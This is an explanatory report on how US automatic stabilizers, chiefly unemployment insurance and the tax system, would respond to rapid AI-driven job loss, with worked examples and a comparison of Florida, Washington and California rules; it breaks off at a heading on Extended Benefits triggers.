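# Would US Automatic Stabilizers Cushion a Rapid AI-Driven Loss of Jobs?

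## Automatic stabilizers and the kind of job loss AI could cause

Automatic stabilizers are taxes and public benefits that offset part of a fall in income without Congress having to pass a new law. When an American worker loses a job, their income and payroll taxes fall at once. Unemployment insurance (UI), a joint federal and state program, may then pay part of the lost wage for a limited time, and a household whose income drops low enough can get money for food from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP).

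An emergency expansion is a temporary increase in benefits that Congress must vote for during a crisis. The best-known example is the extra $600 a week that the CARES Act added to unemployment checks in the spring of 2020. Workers can count on an automatic stabilizer in advance, but an emergency expansion depends on who holds Congress and how alarmed they are. People often confuse the two because the money can come from the same state office and even in the same payment.

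Automatic stabilizers protect households from a sudden loss of income and hold up total spending, so that one round of layoffs does less to cause the next. The effect on spending is less certain. A household that has savings or can borrow may spend about the same amount with or without benefits, at least if it expects the loss to be short. Benefits change spending mostly among people who have little saved and cannot borrow, whom economists call liquidity constrained. But even a household with savings has reason to cut back once it concludes that its old salary is gone for good.

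### Measuring the cushion

Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2010), in *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis*, measure the cushion with an income stabilization coefficient:

coefficient = 1 − (change in disposable income ÷ change in market income)

Market income is what people receive from work, business and property. Disposable income is what remains after direct taxes and social insurance contributions, plus any cash benefits. A coefficient of 0.4 means that the tax and benefit system absorbs 40 percent of a loss in market income and households bear the other 60 percent.

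Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and pays $100 in income tax and $76.50 in payroll tax (the employee's share for Social Security and Medicare is 7.65 percent), leaving $823.50 in take-home pay. The worker then loses the job and draws $400 a week in UI, which is subject to income tax but not payroll tax. If the income tax on the benefit is $20, disposable income is $380. Market income has fallen by $1,000 and disposable income by $443.50, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.4435, or about 0.56. UI provides $400 of the cushion, lower income tax $80 and the end of payroll tax $76.50.

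Now suppose a coworker with the same pay also loses their job but gets no UI. The coworker's disposable income falls by the full $823.50, and the coefficient is about 0.18. This cushion consists entirely of taxes no longer owed on the lost wages, so it gives the coworker no money to spend. For the two workers together, the coefficient is about 0.37.

Taxes still act as a stabilizer, especially for people who keep working on lower pay. A flat income tax of 40 percent absorbs 40 percent of any pay cut, and a progressive tax absorbs more than its average rate, because the last dollars earned are taxed at the highest rate. Taxes also respond quickly, since withholding stops with the first missing paycheck. A worker laid off in July may also get a refund the next spring, because the employer withheld tax as if the job would last all year. The federal government can borrow to cover the missing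 revenue. States have much less room to do so, because fiscal rules keep their operating budgets close to balance (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). A state that collects less income tax in a slump may therefore have to cut spending or raise other revenue, which would undo some of the stabilizing effect.

The standard comparison of the whole tax and benefit system in the United States and Europe is Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2012), the published version of the same three economists' work. It uses household data and computer models of tax and benefit rules to simulate two shocks in the United States and 19 European countries. In the first, every household's gross income falls by 5 percent. In the second, enough households lose jobs to raise the unemployment rate by five percentage points.

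| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the income shock absorbed | 32% | 38% |
| Share of the unemployment shock absorbed | 34% | 47% |

The American figure is nearly the same in both rows, but the European figure is much higher for the unemployment shock. Generous unemployment benefits explain much of that difference. The 2010 draft found that income tax alone absorbed more of the proportional shock in the United States than it did on average in Europe. The American system therefore comes fairly close to Europe's when everyone takes a small pay cut, but falls well behind when a few people lose all their pay. Job loss from AI would look more like the second case.

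The effect on spending is smaller still. Dolls and colleagues (2012) estimate that stabilizers offset up to 20 percent of the shock to demand in the United States and up to 30 percent in the EU. An earlier American study by Auerbach and Feenberg put the figure at around 15 percent, but it left out unemployment benefits and state income taxes. These estimates are all old, and the 2012 simulations used the rules in force before 2008 and held people's behavior fixed, so they are better evidence about the general structure of the American system than about its exact strength in 2026.

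A single coefficient also leaves out a lot. The worker in the example had a coefficient of 0.56 only while UI lasted, and it would drop to the coworker's 0.18 in the week UI ran out. Judging each program on five tests is more useful. *Coverage* is who gets paid at all, which was the whole difference between the two workers. *Adequacy* is how much they get, usually measured by the replacement rate, which is benefits as a share of previous earnings (40 percent in the example). *Duration* is how long the payments last. *Speed* is how soon they start. *Financing* is who pays, and whether the money holds out when many people claim at the same time. A program that does well on four of these tests can still leave people who lose their jobs unprotected because of the fifth.

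### How losing a job to technology differs from a recession layoff

Economists distinguish cyclical job loss, which results from a temporary fall in spending, from structural job loss, which results from a lasting fall in demand for a kind of work. A hotel that lays off desk clerks in a recession will need desk clerks again when guests return, but a company that has automated its billing will not need billing clerks again even when the economy recovers. Both kinds of job loss produce displaced workers, people who lose a job because the position disappears rather than because of anything they did.

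Losing a long-held job can reduce a worker's earnings for years, even when technology isn't the cause. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, matched workers' earnings histories with records on their employers in Pennsylvania. They followed people who had been with a firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986 as the firm declined, and compared them with workers who stayed employed. In the long term, the displaced workers' annual earnings losses averaged 25 percent. Earnings began to fall before the job ended, and the size of the loss depended only slightly on age and sex and more on the local labor market and the worker's old industry. Workers with that much seniority are a small part of all layoffs, so the 25 percent estimate is a better guide to what a clerk with 15 years at one insurance company would lose than to what a typical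 laid-off worker would.

Earnings losses also depend on when workers lose their jobs. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) cites work by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, which found that men displaced when national unemployment was above 8 percent had earnings losses twice as large as men displaced when it was below 6 percent.

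*Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska 2023) attributes 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Braxton and Taska used the text of nearly all online job vacancies to measure how much computer and software requirements rose within each occupation from 2007 to 2017, then examined the earnings of workers displaced from those occupations. Workers from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most. According to Braxton and Taska's summary of the same title, the loss comes mainly from people who switch occupations. Their old occupation is still hiring, but the new openings require skills they lack, so they take lower-paid jobs where their old skills still count. This process is somewhat different from a machine taking over the job. If AI eliminates openings as well as changing them, the 45 percent estimate may not apply.

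The most direct estimate comes from a Goldman Sachs research note by Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*. Mei and Rindels used long-running federal surveys of more than 20,000 people in two groups, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. They identified the occupations where technology cut employment most in each decade since 1980, then compared workers displaced from them with other displaced workers and with people who were never displaced. Workers displaced from these occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their real earnings on re-employment had fallen by over 3 percent more. Over ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less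 than those of other displaced workers.

A recession widened the unemployment gap between workers displaced by technology and other displaced workers by about another three weeks. It also raised the risks of losing the next job and of leaving the labor force by about five percentage points each. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost roughly half as much as others displaced by technology. Workers who took vocational or technical training within three years had about two percentage points more wage growth over the decade, although people who sign up for training may differ in ways that would have helped them anyway.

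These findings point to a weakness in the American system. Much of a displaced worker's loss comes from lower pay in the next job, but UI generally stops when a full-time job begins. After that, only lower taxes and, for low-income households, benefits offset the loss. If the worker in the example goes back to work at $750 a week, and each dollar of lost pay reduces income tax by 12 cents and payroll tax by 7.65 cents, lower taxes offset about $49 of the $250 weekly loss. The worker bears the other $201 for as long as the lower wage lasts.

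The replacement of telephone operators is the closest historical parallel to an AI shock that hits one occupation hard. About 2 percent of working women were switchboard operators in both 1920 and 1930. AT&T then replaced operators with dial equipment city by city, which created a natural experiment. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* uses linked census records to follow individual operators and compares those in cities that had switched to dial with similar working women in cities that had not. Ten years later, the operators in dial cities were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Many women of the period left paid work when they married or had children, and Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation* cautions that this tempers the size of the effect.

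Young women who entered the workforce later did much better. The 2024 published version of *Answering the Call of Automation* estimates that dial service may have closed off entry-level jobs for as much as 10 to 15 percent of the hardest-hit cohorts. Employment among those cohorts did not fall, because typing, secretarial and restaurant work was growing, though the youngest, aged 16 to 18, were more likely to end up in lower-paying jobs. In this episode, the labor market adjusted fairly well to reduced hiring but badly to the loss of existing careers.

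### AI and American jobs in late 2026

The national statistics for November 2026 do not show mass displacement. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that payrolls shrank by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that revisions cut another 78,000 jobs from September and October. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people that month, bringing its decline over the year to a million. About 6.9 million people were unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

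Economists disagree about these figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong," saying that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it shockingly weak and said the country was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" market. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas described a "new normal" in which productivity grows but employment barely does. AI could produce the pattern Husby describes, but so could other things, and the monthly totals cannot show which is responsible.

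Layoff announcements give a more direct but rougher view. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers make public. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the November total at 75,321, up 71 percent from October, and the total for the first eleven months of 2026 at 692,510, down 41 percent from a year earlier. That decline is less reassuring than it looks because more than half of it comes from a 92 percent drop in announced government cuts, which were very high in 2025. Technology companies announced 16 percent more cuts than the year before.

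Employers blamed AI for 28 percent of the November cuts, and those giving that reason now included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). From January to November, the firm counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI, which was 21 percent of the total and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

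These are the employers' own explanations, and a company may prefer to credit AI rather than admit to weak sales. Some of the plans also stretch over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. The trend is steep, but it starts from a low base, and 142,393 is about 2 percent of the number of people unemployed in November.

Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI is reducing payroll growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, mostly in technology, management consulting and graphic design, the Miami Herald reports. He expects AI to eventually displace 9 percent of workers, about 15 million people. In a Goldman Sachs discussion of the forecast, Briggs said he expected this to add less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate in any single year, assuming new jobs absorb people as they have in the past.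 Faster job losses could raise unemployment by more.

The evidence on young workers is stronger than the evidence on the whole labor market, but more disputed. A Brookings research review describes a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that used detailed records from the payroll company ADP. The study found that employment fell more for young workers in occupations with high AI exposure, where AI can do or help with a large share of the tasks, but not in occupations with low exposure. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman's tracker shows a slight positive correlation across industries between AI adoption and unemployment among people under 30.

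The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* disputes the inference. Its author, an economist who studied the question with Molly Kinder of Brookings, found no mass disruption from AI so far, and cites the Economic Innovation Group for the same conclusion. The essay's main objection to the studies of young workers is that the declines began right after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when companies had hardly worked out what to do with the technology, so something else in the economy may have caused them. This is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the early part of the decline, but it has less force against attributing any decline in 2025 or 2026 to AI, because businesses were using it at scale by then.

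### Layoffs and missing jobs

An employer can shrink a department by dismissing people or by leaving posts empty as people quit and retire. Which happens depends a lot on the pace of change. Dynan and colleagues point out that few workers lose a job when demand for a skill fades slowly, because some of the people who have it retire and newcomers train for something else. A sharp drop in demand puts many people out of work.

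American stabilizers respond almost entirely to the sharp case. A laid-off worker can claim UI based on past wages and may owe less tax, but a graduate who can't find a first job has no past wages and no tax bill to reduce. The stabilization coefficient doesn't capture the graduate's loss because their market income hasn't fallen, even though they may be tens of thousands of dollars a year worse off than an otherwise identical graduate five years earlier. SNAP may help if the household is poor enough. The unemployment rate can also miss the problem, because people who give up looking for work aren't counted, and a low rate keeps extra weeks of UI from becoming available. The decline in the labor force in 2026 is not evidence of hidden AI unemployment, since retirement or lower immigration could equally well have caused it, but it does make the 4.0 percent unemployment rate a poor warning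 sign.

Past evidence is somewhat reassuring about young workers. The later cohorts of would-be telephone operators found other work, and younger workers in Mei and Rindels' data recovered better because they changed occupations more easily. But both results depend on the availability of other jobs, and few industries are hiring in late 2026, so it is unclear how far they apply.

### Which exposed workers could adapt

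If layoffs come, they will not hurt everyone equally. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the workforce, on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The score averages four things: savings that workers can quickly turn into cash, how well their skills carry over to other (preferably growing) occupations, the density of their local labor markets, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. Manning and Aguirre then compare the scores with a standard measure of exposure to AI.

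*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that exposure and adaptability are positively correlated, at about 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptability, such as web designer, marketing manager and financial analyst. But 6.1 million workers, 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, are in occupations that combine high exposure with adaptability in the bottom quarter. They include 2.5 million general office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, and 156,000 eligibility interviewers, who process applications for government benefits. Women make up 86 percent of the group. Its share of workers is highest in college towns and state capitals, because universities and state governments employ many clerical staff.

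Of the four components, savings had the strongest link with exposure, at 0.59. Many exposed professionals could therefore live off their savings for a while, and a UI check would change their spending less in the first months. Clerical workers with little saved would cut back almost immediately, so the same check would protect them more and hold up more spending.

Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that the index has limits. It doesn't predict who will lose a job. It gives every worker the average score for their occupation, so a secretary with a paid-off house and large savings gets the same score as one with neither. It also relies on studies of past displacement, when most other occupations were largely unaffected. If AI made the same skills redundant across many occupations at once, a software developer's skills might not help them find other work, and displaced office clerks crowding into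 child care would change the job prospects of the people already working there.

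## Regular unemployment insurance

States run UI within broad federal rules. Each state decides how much work a person must have done to qualify, how to calculate the weekly benefit and how many weeks to pay it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026) lists each state's choices. They differ so much that two people who did the same job for the same pay can get very different benefits.

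### From layoff to last payment

A worker who loses a job applies to the state agency, usually online. The agency checks what the worker earned in a base period, typically the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. For someone who applies in early December 2026, that means July 2025 through June 2026. Florida requires wages in at least two of those quarters, totaling at least $3,400 and at least 1.5 times the wages in the best quarter. Washington requires 680 hours of work, or about 17 weeks full-time.

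Almost anyone who has held an office job for more than a year passes these tests, but people at the start of a career often don't. Suppose a graduate starts a first job on July 1, 2026 and loses it in early December. The standard base period ended on June 30, so it includes none of this work. Washington also accepts an alternate base period of the last four completed quarters, but that adds only July through September, about 520 hours. After five months of full-time work, the graduate qualifies in neither state. In Washington they could qualify by waiting until January to apply, when the hours from October onward would also count. A graduate who never found a job doesn't qualify in any state, and parents returning to work after several years at home usually don't either.

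Freelance income doesn't count toward eligibility, because regular UI covers only wages from employers who pay into the system. An illustrator who left a staff job in 2023 to work for clients can't collect regular UI if the clients switch to AI-generated images. Someone who loses a salaried job and freelances while looking for another can still claim benefits but must report the freelance income. Florida ignores the first $58 a week and subtracts the rest from the benefit dollar for dollar, according to the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023). Washington subtracts 75 cents of each dollar above $5.

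The agency also asks why the job ended. A worker whose position disappears qualifies, but every state disqualifies people who quit without good cause, and states define good cause differently, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. These rules matter when a company cuts staff by encouraging people to leave. An employee who sees layoffs coming and resigns to retrain will probably get no benefits, while a colleague who waits to be laid off will get them. Whether workers who take voluntary buyouts qualify depends on the state and on how the employer words the offer.

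Severance pay can delay benefits. Some states ignore it, but others treat it as continued wages, so a worker with 12 weeks of severance gets no UI until the fourth month. The legal basis of the payment can also matter. According to *Severance and UI*, a guide from the payroll software company TimeTrex, New York does not count money an employer pays under the federal law on advance notice of mass layoffs. New Jersey requires severance of one week's pay per year of service in large layoffs and generally lets workers collect it alongside UI.

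Once the agency approves a claim, the worker must keep certifying that they are able to work, available for work and looking for it. Florida claimants do this at least every two weeks, and the local job center CareerSource CLM tells them to list five work-search contacts for each week they claim (*Reemployment Assistance Benefits*). Taking a full-time training course can end a claim unless the state has approved the course, because a student may not count as available for work.

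### A $100,000 worker in Florida and Washington

An office worker who earned a steady $100,000 a year made $25,000 a quarter, or $1,923 a week. Florida's formula sets the weekly benefit at one twenty-sixth of wages in the best quarter, or $961. Washington's sets it at 3.85 percent of average wages in the two best quarters, or $962. Both formulas would replace half the worker's old wage, but each state caps the benefit. Florida's maximum is $275, so the worker would receive only that amount there. Washington's maximum rose to $1,208 for claims opened from July 5, 2026, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *New average annual wage estimates adjust unemployment insurance and paid leave benefits* (2026), so the worker would receive the full $962.

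| | Florida | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit under the formula | $961 | $962 |
| State maximum | $275 | $1,208 |
| Weekly benefit paid | $275 | $962 |
| Replacement rate | 14% | 50% |
| Weeks available | 12 | 26 |
| Total if the worker uses every week | $3,300 | $25,012 |

The Florida total is less than two weeks of the worker's old salary. The Washington total is 13 weeks of it.

Florida's limit of $275 a week applies to anyone who made more than $7,150 in their best quarter. That is equivalent to $28,600 a year, slightly less than a full-time job at the state's minimum wage pays. A clerk on $40,000 therefore gets 36 percent of their old wage in Florida, but would get half in Washington. The average Florida benefit in mid-2026 was $266, against $704 in Hawaii, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Minimum Disaster Unemployment Assistance (DUA) Weekly Benefit Amount* (2026).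 Since Florida's average is so close to its maximum, most claimants there must be at or near the limit. Washington recalculates its maximum every year as 63 percent of the state's average weekly wage, but Florida's law sets a fixed dollar amount, so inflation reduces its value until the legislature raises it.

Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but 16 pay for fewer. The lowest maximum is 12 weeks, in Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee, according to *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning research group. Many people in states with a 26-week maximum get less, because most of those states give fewer weeks to workers with short or irregular earnings histories. Only nine jurisdictions, including New York and Illinois, give the full 26 weeks to everyone who qualifies.

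Eleven states adjust the number of weeks of benefits to economic conditions, which makes the program more of an automatic stabilizer, but Florida's version responds slowly. Florida adds a week for each half point of unemployment above 5 percent, up to a total of 23. It measures unemployment only in the third quarter, and applies the result to claims filed in the next calendar year. If a wave of AI layoffs began in February, people who lost their jobs that spring would still get 12 weeks, and the longer limit would start the following January.

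### Who gets paid

Macaluso (2026), in *What Unemployment Insurance Claims Can — and Cannot — Tell Us*, puts the national recipiency rate at only a quarter to a third. State rates in 2024 ranged from under 9 percent in Kentucky to nearly 59 percent in Minnesota, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Seven Ways States Can Support More Workers with UI* (2025). The group advocates for broader benefits, but the figures come from the Department of Labor. Kentucky's maximum benefit is $720 a week, well over twice Florida's, so a state can offer fairly generous benefits and still pay very few unemployed people.

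A low recipiency rate can mean that few unemployed people qualify or that few of those who qualify collect. The St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026) separates the two by applying each state's rules to the work histories of people in a large Census Bureau survey. Averaged over 1996 to 2016, the share of unemployed people who were eligible ranged from 30.5 percent in Alaska to 70.3 percent in New Hampshire. The share of eligible people who collected ranged from 44.6 to 88.3 percent, with Florida in the lowest fifth of states. These averages predate some current rules, but they show that an eligible worker may well not collect benefits.

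A federal survey of people unemployed in 2022 gives some of the reasons. *AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026) reports that nearly 75 percent had not applied for benefits. Of those, 55 percent thought they weren't eligible, for example because they had quit, worked too little or used up their benefits. Another 17 percent expected to find a job soon. Only about 55 percent of applicants received benefits. These figures imply that about 14 percent of the unemployed received benefits, well below Macaluso's range. People often fail to report benefits in household surveys, which may explain part of the gap.

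Only some of the people who think they are ineligible are right. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a Columbia professor and former Labor Department official, told Munis that many workers wrongly believe quitting always disqualifies them, although harassment or a breach of workplace law can count as a good reason to leave. Hertel-Fernandez's research with NELP found that people with more education and higher earnings are much more likely to apply, and that workers of color are less likely to think they qualify. Union members apply at twice the rate of other workers, perhaps because the union helps with the paperwork. About a quarter of applicants say their employer tried to contest the claim.

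The national recipiency rate probably understates how well UI would cover people whose jobs AI eliminated. The unemployed include students looking for a first job, people returning to work after years away and people who quit, and most people in these groups have no claim. An accountant laid off after ten years at one firm would almost certainly have one. Coverage would be worse for clerical workers with interrupted work histories, and worse still for contractors.

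### Why claims did not rise with unemployment

UI can stabilize spending in a downturn only if it pays more people as unemployment rises. NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) reports that the number of unemployed people grew by nearly 700,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, to 7.57 million. But 1.85 million people were drawing state benefits at the end of that period, the same number as a year earlier. The unemployment rate rose by 0.9 percentage points in both Florida and Oregon during 2025, yet the number of recipients rose by 18 percent in Oregon and fell by 13 percent in Florida. In Arkansas, Arizona and West Virginia, the unemployment rate rose by at least half a point while the number of recipients fell by more than a fifth.

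NELP mostly blames restrictive state rules, but these can only be part of the explanation. Unchanged rules should keep the number of recipients low every year, but they don't explain why it would fall as unemployment rises. NELP's table also shows the opposite pattern in Colorado, where unemployment fell by 0.8 points and the number of recipients rose by nearly 9 percent.

Macaluso, an economist at the Richmond Fed, offers a better explanation of the national trend by separating arrivals on the benefit rolls from exits. The rolls grew by 560,000 people from mid-2022 to a peak in August 2025, then shrank by 149,000 by the following June. Macaluso recalculated the change in each period with either the arrival rate or the exit rate held fixed. Slower exits alone account for 451,000 of the rise, and fewer arrivals alone account for 142,000 of the fall. Fewer people were losing jobs, but those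 who did were having more trouble finding new ones. The share of recipients leaving the rolls each week fell from 15.2 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in the first half of 2026.

The weekly count also drops people who use up their benefits, whether or not they have found work. Exhaustion accounted for 3.3 percent of exits in 2022 and 7.3 percent in the year to June 2026. In the five states with a 12-week limit, it accounted for nearly half. A short limit therefore keeps long-term unemployment out of the count and stops the count from growing much when jobs become scarce. But it can't make the count fall on its own, because if as many people filed as before and fewer found work, the count would still grow a little. The declines in Florida and Arkansas must also reflect fewer new claims or fewer approvals.

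Macaluso considers even 7.3 percent too low, because the calculation uses each state's maximum and many workers qualify for fewer weeks. The U.S. Department of Labor measures how many people exhaust their benefits more directly, by comparing the number drawing their final payment with the number who started benefits about six months earlier. By that measure, 36 percent of recipients ran out of benefits in the year to July 2026. The average recipient drew benefits for 15.9 weeks, which is longer than Florida's full entitlement.

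The other likely reason is that many of the newly unemployed had never been laid off. Employ America's *It Wasn't a Recession* (2026) finds that the weakness in the labor market was concentrated among people aged 16 to 29, while labor force participation rose sharply among those aged 30 to 64. A person who starts looking for work and finds none raises the unemployment rate but usually cannot claim UI. If this is the main cause, UI was working as designed, but would respond just as weakly if AI reduced hiring without causing layoffs.

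Claims remained low later in the year. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) reports 206,000 new claims for the week ending August 15 and an insured unemployment rate of 1.2 percent. This rate is the share of workers in UI-covered jobs who are drawing regular benefits, and several programs use it to determine whether a state gets extra weeks of benefits. In the fall of 2026, CBPP found that Extended Benefits were not available in any state.

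### Payment speed and state computer systems

UI takes longer to help than lower taxes do. Most states don't pay benefits for the first week of unemployment. The federal standard is for states to issue at least 87 percent of first payments within 14 days of the end of the first payable week, or within 21 days in states that pay from the first week. Even in a state that meets the standard, a worker who files immediately could wait four weeks for money, and the slowest 13 percent of first payments could take much longer. Disputed claims usually take longer because the agency has to hear from both sides. A clerical worker with little saved can miss a rent payment before receiving any UI.

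Many states had severe payment delays during the pandemic, and Munis reports that delays continue. One cause is that some agencies still depend on decades-old software that is hard to change quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has listed UI as a high-risk program since 2022. Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to improve the system but took back half of it in 2023. In May 2025, the Department of Labor canceled about $400 million in modernization grants.

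These systems are under little strain now. They received about 200,000 new claims a week in the summer of 2026, compared with around six million in the worst week of 2020. A rapid AI shock would probably produce a number between the two. Claims from office workers with a single employer and a clear layoff notice are simple, so an agency could process many of them fairly quickly if its website stayed up. Claims from contractors, people with severance packages and workers whose employers contest the claim take more staff time.

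### State trust funds and employer taxes

Employers finance regular UI through a state payroll tax, which goes into the state's trust fund at the U.S. Treasury. The tax applies only to each worker's annual wages up to a limit called the taxable wage base. In Florida and California the base is $7,000, so an employer pays the same tax for a worker earning $20,000 as for one earning $200,000. Washington's base is $78,200 in 2026, the highest in the country according to *Average annual wage is up 4.9%* (Makings, 2026). It rises to $82,000 in 2027.

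Under experience rating, a company pays a higher tax rate in later years if its former workers draw more in benefits. This discourages casual layoffs, but it also gives employers a reason to contest claims. Once a company's rate reaches the state maximum, further layoffs don't raise it.

Because of low tax limits, some states collect very little revenue to cover a long claim. The figures below compare the most an employer can pay in tax for one worker each year, before surcharges, with the most the $100,000 worker could draw in benefits.

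| | Taxable wage base | Maximum rate | Maximum annual tax per worker | Total benefits | Years of maximum tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $7,000 | 5.4% | $378 | $3,300 | 9 |
| Washington | $78,200 | 5.4% | $4,223 | $25,012 | 6 |
| California | $7,000 | 6.2% | $434 | $11,700 | 27 |

Florida keeps its unemployment taxes low by paying out little in benefits, while Washington State collects enough tax to support higher benefits. California has the same taxable wage base as Florida but pays up to $450 a week for up to 26 weeks, so its fund has trouble covering benefits even in good years.

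A state whose UI trust fund runs out of money can borrow from the federal government, so unemployed workers keep getting benefits. If the loan stays unpaid for about two years, the state's employers start to owe more federal UI tax. A credit normally cuts this tax from 6 percent to 0.6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or $42. The credit then shrinks by 0.3 points a year, which raises the tax by another $21 per worker each year until the state repays the loan. The state also owes interest, which it can't pay from its UI trust fund.

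California has been in debt since 2020 and still owes roughly $20 billion. According to the Department of Labor, all states together paid $34.4 billion in regular benefits in 2025, so California's debt is more than half of that total. Under the credit rule, its employers owe an extra $105 per worker for 2026. The usual federal standard for solvency is a reserve large enough to pay a year of benefits at the level of past bad years, and California would have to repay all its debt before building one.

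The tax increases tend to arrive while the economy is recovering, when employers are deciding whether to hire. Because the tax applies only to a low wage base, it is roughly the same for every worker. An increase is therefore tiny relative to a $100,000 salary but larger relative to the pay from a part-time or low-wage job, and displaced clerks might need some of those jobs. A state can also save money by cutting benefits, as several did after the Great Recession by reducing the number of weeks workers could collect them.

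Permanent job losses would strain this arrangement more than temporary ones. If a California company replaced 400 of its 1,000 employees with software and each drew the full $11,700, the state would pay out $4.68 million. The company would owe at most about $260,000 a year in UI tax on its remaining 600 employees, so it would need 18 years at the maximum rate to cover the cost. A hotel that reopens after a recession rehires its staff and starts paying tax on them again, but this company's payroll would stay small, and it would pay no UI tax on the software. Other employers would end up covering much of the cost, or the state would borrow.

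### Automation, wages and job search

The best direct evidence on UI and automation comes from industrial robots. *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compares American local labor markets between 2000 and 2007. Factories might install robots because local conditions are already changing, so Brollo predicts each area's robot use from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.6 percentage points and average hourly wages by about 0.8 percent, relative to other areas.

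Brollo then asks whether the damage was smaller in states with generous UI, meaning those where the maximum weekly benefit multiplied by the maximum number of weeks was above the median in 2000. Leaving out the control variables, the comparison is:

change in wages = β × robots + δ × generous UI + α × (robots × generous UI)

Brollo estimates that robots reduced wages only about a third as much in states with generous unemployment insurance (UI) as in less generous states. The benefit was concentrated among workers without a college degree. Brollo attributes the smaller decline to UI giving displaced workers time to find jobs that suited their skills instead of taking the first one available.

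This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that better matches were the reason. The study measures average wages across whole areas and does not follow displaced workers from one job to the next. Wages could also have held up because low-paid workers stopped looking for jobs and dropped out of the average. Brollo argues against this on the grounds that employment fell by about the same amount in both groups of states. States with generous UI may differ in other ways too, but those differences would have to explain why wages fell less there even though employment fell about as much.

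UI saved no jobs in the long run, and it didn't prevent the small rise in poverty that followed robot adoption, though generous cash welfare for poor families did offset that rise. The period also differs from the present in important ways, because robot use grew by only about one robot per thousand workers over seven years and every state offered at least 26 weeks of UI. Most of the difference in UI generosity came from the size of the weekly benefit, so the study provides little evidence on how workers would fare with 12 weeks of UI.

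The main argument against longer benefits is that people who have them take longer to find work. In a 1990 study of American workers, Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer estimated that each extra week of available benefits lengthened the average spell of unemployment by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks. If that held today, raising a 12-week limit to 26 would add two to three weeks to the average spell. The estimate is old, and it includes people waiting for a former employer to call them back. Employers are less likely to call back workers whose jobs they have automated.

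A slower job search is sometimes worthwhile. Raj Chetty found in 2008 that about 60 percent of the effect of UI on the length of unemployment came from giving people cash they lacked, rather than from weakening the reward for taking a job. Benefits lengthened unemployment much more among households with little money to draw on. Lump-sum severance payments had a similar effect on these households, even though workers keep severance after starting a new job. This suggests that people without savings often take a job sooner than they would if they could afford to keep looking.

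It is less clear whether the extra time leads to better pay. Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber compared Austrian workers just above and below an age at which benefits became nine weeks longer, and found that the extension raised pay in the next job by about half a percent. In Germany, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender used similar age cutoffs and found that longer benefits slightly lowered pay, mainly because employers offered less to people who had been out of work longer. Both effects are small compared with what displaced workers typically lose in earnings. Longer UI would mainly help displaced office workers keep up their spending while they search. Workers whose occupation is disappearing probably need more time to search than those who can take the same job at another company.

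## Extended Benefits and the long unemployment of 2008 to 2013

Extended Benefits (EB), a program Congress created in 1970, can continue the same weekly payment for more weeks after a worker uses up regular UI, if unemployment in the state has passed a set threshold, or trigger. EB is an automatic stabilizer, but no state has had an EB period since New Jersey's ended on April 9, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*, updated in July 2026.

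### The triggers

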